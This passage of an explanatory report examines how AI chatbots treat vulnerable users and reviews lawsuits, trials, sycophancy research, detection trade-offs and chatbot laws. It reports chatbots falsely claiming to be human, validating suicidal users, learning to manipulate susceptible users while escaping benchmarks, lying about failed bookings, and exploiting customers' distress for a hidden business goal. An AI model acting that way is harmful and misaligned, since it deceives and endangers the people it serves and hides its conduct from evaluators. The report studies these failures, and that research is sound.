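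Evidence on harm is harder to find. In JED's survey, students who turned to AI when distressed had worse mental health and more often reported past suicidal thoughts or attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads JED's research, told NPR that the data can't show which came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who led the keystroke study, thinks the influence may run both ways. She bases this on preliminary data, including a survey of middle-school students in one American state.

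Some research suggests that artificial characters can influence what teenagers do. Nagata and colleagues mention an experiment in which adolescents took more risks after an avatar encouraged them to and fewer after one discouraged them. They also cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Younger adolescents reported this more often. A little over 60% of those surveyed had used such chatbots, so if the 14.7% refers to everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users reported this. That is surprisingly high, and some of the answers may describe role-play or attempts to provoke the chatbot. Even a tenth of that rate would be alarming, but it would be stronger evidence about how chatbots behave than about whether a 14-year-old is easier to influence than an adult.

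### The Garcia and Raine cases

Two American lawsuits have drawn attention to the risks for teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had formed an obsessive relationship with a chatbot and that it had encouraged him to attempt suicide, Scientific American reported. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

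Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November. It said that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

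OpenAI's first point, about baseline risk, doesn't rule out that the chatbot made things worse. A bad reply may most affect someone who is already suicidal. The number of referrals to help doesn't rule it out either, because a single reply that helps someone plan suicide could outweigh many that mention a crisis line.

Chat logs from a single case can prove that an assistant behaved dangerously and that a safeguard failed, but not how often this happens or whether a teenager who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot. Suppose 100 out of every million teenagers die by suicide in a year and 12% of teenagers have sought emotional support from a chatbot. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 12 of those 100 would have sought such support, and probably more, because distressed teenagers are more likely to confide in chatbots.

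### Older people

There is much less evidence about older people. They use chatbots less than younger people for now. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of Americans aged 65 and over had used a chatbot to search for information, compared with 54% of those under 30. Older adults were less likely to seek emotional support from one, too. But many older people live alone, and companies market robots and voice assistants to them as companions.

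The best-known trials tested Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes noises when stroked. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care home to sessions with Paro or to the home's usual activities. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen in the Paro group compared with the others. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017) reports a larger trial by Moyle, Jones and colleagues, with 415 Australian care-home residents who had dementia. They received Paro, the same seal switched off, or their usual care. The working robot held people's attention better than the switched-off one but was no better for their mood or agitation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

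These trials show that a machine can comfort some older people, but not that an agreeable chatbot is safe for them. Paro can't talk, so it can't confirm a resident's suspicion that her daughter is stealing from her. Evidence on devices that do talk is weaker. *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021) studied 16 people aged 75 or over who lived alone and were given an Amazon voice assistant. They became less lonely in the first four weeks, but the study had no comparison group, and the device could hold only simple exchanges.

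Cognitive impairment, such as dementia or the effects of a stroke, is a more specific reason for concern than age. Most people can check a chatbot's claims against what they know and remember. Someone with a failing memory may forget his wife telling him yesterday that the friendly woman in his messages is software. If he suspects a neighbour of theft and the assistant agrees, he may also be less able to notice that it is relying only on his account.

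Reuters reported the clearest example in August 2025. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It repeatedly assured him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him a New York address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later, in March 2025. The fall was an accident, but he would not have made the journey without the invitation.

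The chatbot's worst fault was falsely claiming to be human, which goes beyond agreeing with a user. A notice identified the messages as AI-generated, but such a notice helps only people who can read, understand and remember it. If the chatbot had never claimed to be a person, the man would have been safer without Meta having to know about his stroke.

### Age or impairment?

Among older people, cognitive impairment is a better marker of risk than age. Suppose one in ten people over 65 has dementia. A special mode for everyone over 65 would then cover nine people without dementia for every one with it, and would miss a 50-year-old with a brain injury. It would also treat competent adults as if they couldn't run their own lives, though most people of 76 can decide for themselves whether to flirt with a chatbot.

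When someone is cognitively impaired, their capacity to consent depends on the decision and the moment. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose to talk to a chatbot in the evenings but unable to judge an investment it recommends. She may also be clearer in the morning than at night. A single label on her account would therefore often be wrong.

Age works better as a marker for minors, but mainly because everyone below a certain age lacks full legal authority to consent to risks. A company therefore doesn't have to assess each child's maturity, although it will make some mistakes about who is a child. There is little direct evidence that age predicts susceptibility. A lonely 19-year-old who talks to a chatbot all night may well be in more danger than a 16-year-old who uses one for chemistry, but an age limit protects only the 16-year-old.

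## Can an assistant recognise a vulnerable user, and how does it treat one?

An age limit doesn't protect a lonely 19-year-old, so a company would have to recognise him from what he writes and how he uses the product. The company could also use that information to exploit him, and a model trained to please people could learn from it that flattery works on him.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

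A model that can tell its users apart may learn to behave badly only with those who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect in a simulation. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 as a therapy chatbot. Another model played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like the highly rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

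The simulated users described temptations, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model can use other details to identify these users.

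Suppose, using invented scores, that encouraging a harmful plan gets 5 points more than honest advice from the susceptible 2% of users, and 1 point less from everyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average score by 0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.88 points, so a model that couldn't identify the susceptible users would score best by staying honest. If it could identify them, it would gain 5 points from each one by encouraging them, and lose nothing by staying honest with everyone else. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying susceptible users, however few there are.

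Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the change, with the model scoring the same after training with 2% susceptible users as it had before. Benchmark questions rarely contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour, and averaging over all users would dilute it. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the benchmark scores. In another simulation, where the chatbot booked travel, removing harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

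These results all come from simulated users, whose descriptions made the susceptible ones fairly easy to identify. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up data from real users in April 2025, but it described the resulting update as flattering users in general rather than singling out a few.

### When the model can't tell users apart

People often don't reveal what they want to hear. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what a model learns in that case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be empathetic, rewarding it based on the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and they varied the share of such users from 0 to 50%. They then tested the model on posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels.

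The model became more willing to side with all posters, not just the validation seekers. Before training, it sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had blamed. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation seekers, and it didn't rise when there were none. Training only lowered the model's threshold for siding with a poster. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before.

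Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among posters at fault, approval rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers stated each user's wish during training, the model mostly reserved its approval for users who wanted validation, as in the earlier experiment. It sided with these users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with other posters than it had been before training.

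The invented scores explain this too. If 25% of users reward encouragement, encouraging everyone raises the average score by 0.5 points (0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1), so even a model that can't tell users apart scores higher by doing it. Hiding information about users from the model therefore protects susceptible users only while there are few of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the mix of users whose reactions go into training, or adding users who reward being challenged.

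### A hidden business goal

A business can get a similar result without any training, by giving the assistant on its website an instruction that customers never see. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026). In one decision, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

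Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they were told to promote, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The researchers compared replies to customers whose messages differed in one sentence, such as "I feel very anxious about this" or "I feel calm about this". Across nine open models, the instruction to promote an option increased exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

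The same disclosure can also prompt a model to protect the customer. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit a customer's situation when the customer said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. It advised one customer in the first group not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the business's choice.

On average, customers who wrote that they had no one in their life to talk to were no more likely to get an exploitative reply than those with family and friends. When models did exploit this disclosure, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone to rely on. But each test covers a single message about one decision, whereas a lonely person may confide in an assistant for months.

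### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so they have far more to infer from than one message. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. The models answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history. The table shows how often the models failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points each kind of background added to that rate.

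| Model | No background | Conversation history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a profile summarising the user had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student also made two models more sycophantic, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. So memory can increase sycophancy even when the model has not identified the user as vulnerable. The results for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, show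 that the increase is avoidable.

Later research suggests that the way systems store memories can also increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on facts that the user had got wrong in an earlier chat. Models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that reread the old chat, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's side of the conversation when creating memories, which makes sense if the system otherwise stores the user's mistake without the correction.

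*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation brought models closer to users emotionally, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the model's role.

### How chatbots respond to people in trouble

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They labelled what users revealed, such as distress or a strong belief, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond with advice, questions, sympathy, agreement or pushback. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave far more advice than the other two, and Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because the data mixed many different characters.

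Only GPT-4.1 had data over time, from 110 people who talked to it weekly for four weeks. The chance that it answered inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often, but rarely challenged what they said. Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual withdrawal from people in distress. A more innocent explanation is that a chatbot with a memory needs fewer follow-up questions in week four because it already has the answers from earlier conversations.

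The researchers also compared users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. When high-scoring users described distress caused by outside events, GPT-4.1 asked them a follow-up question 27 points less often than it asked low-scoring users. Replika asked high-scoring users more questions about inner distress and agreed with their beliefs less. The groups were small, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. The chatbots never saw the scores, so any real difference must come from how these people write or what they write about.

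A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply unsafely. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations between chatbots and simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. A judge model assessed whether the chatbot had recognised how serious the risk was. It also counted the chatbot's harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people. The last column of the table gives the share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

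| Product | Fully recognised suicidal thoughts | Fully recognised a plan | Five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |

Claude recognised plans less often than Gemini but did much less harm, and Grok recognised most crises and still responded badly. Detecting a crisis is therefore useful only if the product then responds sensibly. The audit also can't show how often these products raise false alarms, because every simulated user was suicidal.

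### Answers that are safe only for some people

An assistant can also endanger a vulnerable user with advice that would suit most people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models general questions about health and money. A judge model rated the safety of each answer on a 7-point scale, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, such as someone with a chronic illness, debts and little support, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the profile.

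Including as many as five personal facts in the question raised the score for these users to almost 4. People said they would volunteer nearly the same facts that professionals considered most important, so the remaining gap isn't mainly due to people leaving out important facts. But nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

Real conversations show the same pattern. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. When a user's earlier chats revealed something relevant, such as an ulcer or an eating disorder, a judge model rated the risk of the answer with and without that information. About a quarter of the answers rated low-risk on their own were rated high-risk once the information was included. Ratings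 changed most for fitness advice, where the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points.

Reading a list of illnesses may make a judge stricter, but that can't be the whole explanation, because answers about money in the study by Kempermann and colleagues scored higher when the judge knew that the user was not vulnerable. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT often had the information it needed and used it to adjust its tone, but not its warnings. Both studies report ratings of risk, and neither followed what happened to users.

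### Four ways to detect vulnerability

A company can look for vulnerable users in at least four ways. Each has typical mistakes.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | stated age, topics, writing style, hours of use | a teacher who asks about homework | a 15-year-old who writes like an adult |
| Distress classifier | the wording of messages | a novelist writing about suicide | someone who never mentions their despair |
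| Patterns of use | long sessions, late nights, sudden increases | a nurse who works nights | someone who confides in a few short chats |
| Self-report | a setting or a questionnaire | someone who had one bad day | someone too embarrassed to answer honestly |

The first two are usually classifiers, models trained on examples that people have labelled. A classifier gives each user or message a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more vulnerable people but also wrongly flags more of everyone else. To judge a classifier, we need to know both the share of vulnerable people it catches and the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off.

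Mistakes about age are the easiest to correct, because an adult can prove their age with a document, while a user wrongly judged to be suicidal or lonely has no equivalent proof.

### Why most alarms about rare crises are false

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that the same share of 1,000,000 users, or 1,500 people, are in acute distress, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

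| | In acute distress | Not in acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. People who are not in acute distress outnumber those who are by 666 to 1, so even a decent detector that wrongly flags just 1% of them will produce far more false flags than correct ones.

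Whether this is acceptable depends on what the company does next. If a response brings a benefit $B$ to each person it flags correctly and a cost $C$ to each person it flags by mistake, it does more good than harm when

$$1{,}350 \times B > 9{,}985 \times C$$

The harm from a false alarm therefore has to be less than about a seventh of the benefit of a correct one. The next table applies this to three responses, with invented values for $B$ and $C$.

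| Response | Benefit of a correct flag | Cost of a false alarm | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone and a crisis-line number | 10 | 0.1 | +12,500 |
| Locking the account for a day | 10 | 5 | −36,400 |
| Calling the police | 50 | 20 | −132,200 |

If a detector wrongly flags a novelist, showing a crisis-line number takes up a few seconds of their time, but a police visit can frighten or endanger them. Severe responses can also hurt people the detector flags correctly, since a lockout may take away the only thing a suicidal person is willing to talk to late at night.

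False alarms also accumulate. If the detector checks everyone weekly and its mistakes are random, 41% of people who are never in distress will get at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as the novelist, who might then learn to ignore the warnings.

A company can use a stricter threshold for stronger responses. Suppose the stricter setting catches half of the people in distress and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would produce 750 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 88% would be right. It would also miss the other 750 people in distress. Confirming such a low error rate takes a large test. Even if a test found no false alarms among 30,000 users who were not in distress, the true rate could still be one in 10,000.

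Having human reviewers check the flags helps less than one might expect, because the messages that mislead a classifier, such as dark jokes and song lyrics, can also mislead a tired reviewer. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, 92% of the confirmed flags would be right. If they confirmed 20% of the false flags instead, that share would fall to 38%.

### Privacy, evasion and unequal errors

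To detect distress, a company has to analyse some of the most private things people write. The privacy risk is smaller if the software checks a message, adjusts its reply and keeps no record. A lasting label such as "suicidal" or "lonely" could leak, or advertisers could use it to find people who are easy to sell to. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control. But a detector without a lasting record will miss distress that builds up over weeks.

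People will also try to avoid detection if they dislike what follows. A teenager can borrow a parent's account, and an adult who fears a police visit can describe his own plans as a friend's or move to an app with no safeguards. The detector then misses more of the people in most danger. People have less reason to hide if detection usually leads to a kinder or more careful answer, which is another advantage of mild responses.

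Error rates can also differ between groups. A classifier trained mainly on American English may misread slang or understatement from elsewhere. The simulated users in the suicide audit used expressions from Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Liao and colleagues warn that such language may affect how models built mainly for American or European users respond. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of one group and 3% of another, the second group gets three times as many needless interventions per person.

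Equal error rates across groups wouldn't make the flags equally reliable. Suppose the same detector catches 90% of people in acute distress and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a group where 5 people in 1,000 are in acute distress, about 31% of its flags are right. In a group with one-tenth that rate, only about 4% are. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, a company would have to use different thresholds, and it would then miss a larger share of the people in distress in one group than in the other.

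Companies can avoid some of these problems by checking the assistant's replies instead of classifying its users. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to recognise replies that push an option by exploiting what a customer has disclosed. The best detector classified 83% of replies correctly in a test where half were exploitative. But with the open models, the detectors missed 15 to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16% of those to the comparison customers. The researchers think this may be because comforting someone and exploiting them can involve nearly the same words.

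### Why loneliness is harder to detect

A person in acute distress often says so, and clinicians can broadly agree on which messages are alarming. But loneliness may last for years without appearing in any one message. If someone asks only for help with spreadsheets, the assistant can't tell whether they have friends. To train a classifier to detect loneliness, a company would need many users to fill in a loneliness questionnaire and share their chats, and the loneliest users might be the least willing to do this.

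Assistants can't reliably infer less obvious traits, even from long histories. After two weeks of conversation, GPT 4.1 Mini described the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a user's opening message was a poor guide to whether they wanted validation, with a balanced accuracy of 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each group, and guessing would give 50%. Patterns of use are also a weak guide. In the Character.AI survey, people with few confidants did not use chatbots more intensely than others.

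Suppose that 20% of users are lonely, and that a loneliness detector catches 63% of them and wrongly flags 37% of the rest. Among 1,000,000 users, it would flag 126,000 lonely people and 296,000 others. About 30% of its flags would be right, a higher share than for the much better distress detector, because loneliness is much more common. But it would flag 42% of all users and still miss 74,000 lonely ones. A safeguard mild enough to apply to so many people by mistake could probably apply to everyone, so the company wouldn't need to guess who is lonely.

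## Which safeguards already differ between users?

Lawmakers and companies have introduced safeguards without a reliable way to detect loneliness. These safeguards either apply to everyone or are triggered by things that are easier to observe, such as the user's age, signs of distress in a message or membership of a protected group. The trigger matters as much as the protection, because even a strong safeguard doesn't help users who never trigger it.

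### Rules that cover everyone

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law's notification rule, in New York Statutes' *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (2026), covers every user. At the start of a conversation, the operator must tell users they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required only once a day. The operator must then repeat the notice at least every three hours.

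The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It requires a reminder every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. A 50-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot from seven until eleven every evening would see notices at seven and ten in New York, but none in California if the app was obviously software.

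SB 243 covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so the definition probably includes it. The breadth of such definitions is contested. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

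Tennessee has a narrower rule that applies to all users. Since July 2026, AI systems there may not present themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

There is little reason to expect notices to protect people from sycophancy. In the *Science* experiments on quarrels, people who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A notice also failed to protect the cognitively impaired man who set out to meet "Big sis Billie". A reminder every three hours would rarely or never have appeared in the four-week ChatGPT trial, where even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day. The reminder would reach some people who talk all evening, but telling them that the chatbot is software doesn't correct anything the chatbot has told them.

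### Signs of a crisis

Safeguards for people in a crisis depend on what a user writes, so they cover adults as well as minors. In California, operators of companion chatbots must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must at least refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. New York Statutes' *N.Y. General Business § 1701* (2026) similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Oregon will require chatbots to interrupt the conversation with a referral from January 2027.

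A user who mentions suicide usually sees a phone number on the screen. SB 243 doesn't require a person to read the conversation or contact anyone, so a false alarm does little harm. But the safeguard doesn't help users who never mention suicide, however bad their situation is.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols. The state will publish the data without identifying users. These counts will be weak evidence of whether the referrals helped, because they depend heavily on how sensitive each company's detector is. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold cut the flags from about 11,300 to 850 without changing how many people were in distress. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not to count how many people called the hotline or were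 safe a month later.

Companies also change the assistant's replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. Users don't need to choose this model or report a diagnosis. The next month, OpenAI said a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80% in conversations involving psychosis or mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own standards, and the figures cover the replies rather than what happened to users.

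Anthropic uses a classifier to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and show a banner with sources of help. In Anthropic's December 2025 tests of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. A better model therefore seems to make a large difference, even when the banner is the same.

The audit of simulated suicidal users suggests that referral rules are inadequate. Character.AI's characters usually failed to recognise a suicide plan fully and often behaved harmfully, even though California's rule had taken effect in January 2026. The audit did not test compliance with California law, and a company can apply different protections in different places. But an operator could publish a protocol and show the right crisis line number while its chatbot continued to validate a user's hopelessness.

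### Laws for minors

Age triggers far more protections than any other trait. When an operator knows a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement of sexual conduct. An operator that never learns a user's age does not owe these duties, which weakens the rule. One objection to a stricter standard is that platforms afraid of liability will collect more information about everyone's age, including through identity documents and facial scans, as Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

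Other states have followed California and New York. By June 2026, eleven states had chatbot laws and a twelfth, Hawaii, was awaiting its governor's signature, according to *chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). It describes the laws as having the same basic structure, but the rules on reminders differ. Some states require reminders only for minors, others require them for all users, and some require them hourly for minors but every three hours for adults (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In a four-hour conversation under the last kind of rule, a teenager would see at least three reminders and an adult would see one.

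Washington goes beyond reminders and restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", which include imitating a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. This restriction protects minors, according to IAPP's *a view from dc as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. Lonely adults may be more profitable targets than minors because they have salaries and credit cards. Washington's law and Oregon's both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

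Some newer legislation limits minors' use of chatbots or forbids it altogether. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a package of child-protection bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would prohibit companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) presents this as a ban, but the vote only sent the bill to the governor.

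Congress has considered several bills with similar aims. As introduced in October 2025, the GUARD Act would require chatbots to verify users' ages and would ban minors from using AI companions, according to *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. It would also require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

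The House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. Among other things, it would require parental controls for AI chatbots and let states keep stricter laws. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to concern about reliance on chatbots for emotional support. That concern also applies to isolated adults, but the bill is for children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

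None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. In November, senators still hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a measure in that bill that would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms, but does not report any chatbot rules in it.

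### Companies' protections for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit in the meantime. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. The company planned to identify minors with its own age-estimation model and an outside verification service.

Its future is now uncertain. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves had sued the company (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The filing doesn't show how much the loss of teenage users contributed.

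In early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction to buy the platform for over $32 million. A bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer to the buyer, but those of under-18s will not. The buyer has promised to maintain the current safety and privacy standards, so adults who confided in a character depend on a promise from a company they didn't choose. This is a general weakness of voluntary safeguards, because a new owner can drop them unless the law requires them.

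OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a different version. In September 2025, it introduced parental controls that let a parent link an account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over. Linking the accounts adds stricter content protections and lets the parent set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and switch off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review them and may alert the parent, who otherwise doesn't see the teenager's conversations.

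These controls work only if a parent knows about the chatbot and the teenager accepts the link. In the Pew survey, more teenagers used chatbots than parents realised. The families that most need alerts may be the least likely to set them up. A teenager can also get round the link by logging out and opening another account, as the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler did within minutes when he tested it.

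Age prediction addresses some of these problems because it doesn't need a parent. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether users are under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day they are active. Users it classifies as minors get stricter settings on content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. An adult who gets these settings by mistake can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie, but this means giving up some privacy. Linthicum and the other organisers of the Stanford workshop on AI companions favour checking age once on the device rather than in every app, but they acknowledge that no trusted third-party system exists to do this at scale.

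The other large companies also divide users mainly by age. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18 and looks for signs that a user is younger. Google offers Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that parents supervise and can restrict, and gives teenagers stricter content rules than adults. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant, which they can also confide in.

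There is very little evidence on whether these safeguards have made minors safer. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. Their answers could show what the companies measure. A proper evaluation would also have to follow teenagers after they lost access, since some may have turned to friends and others to an app with fewer protections.

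### Protected groups in European law

European law comes closer to protecting adults according to their vulnerability. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company did not intend this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

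Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, unemployment, heavy debt or migration status can count as a *specific* social or economic situation, but loneliness alone does not, because anyone can be lonely. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may take a broader view. The Commission also notes that exploiting loneliness could still break Article 5(1)(a), a separate ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that protects everyone.

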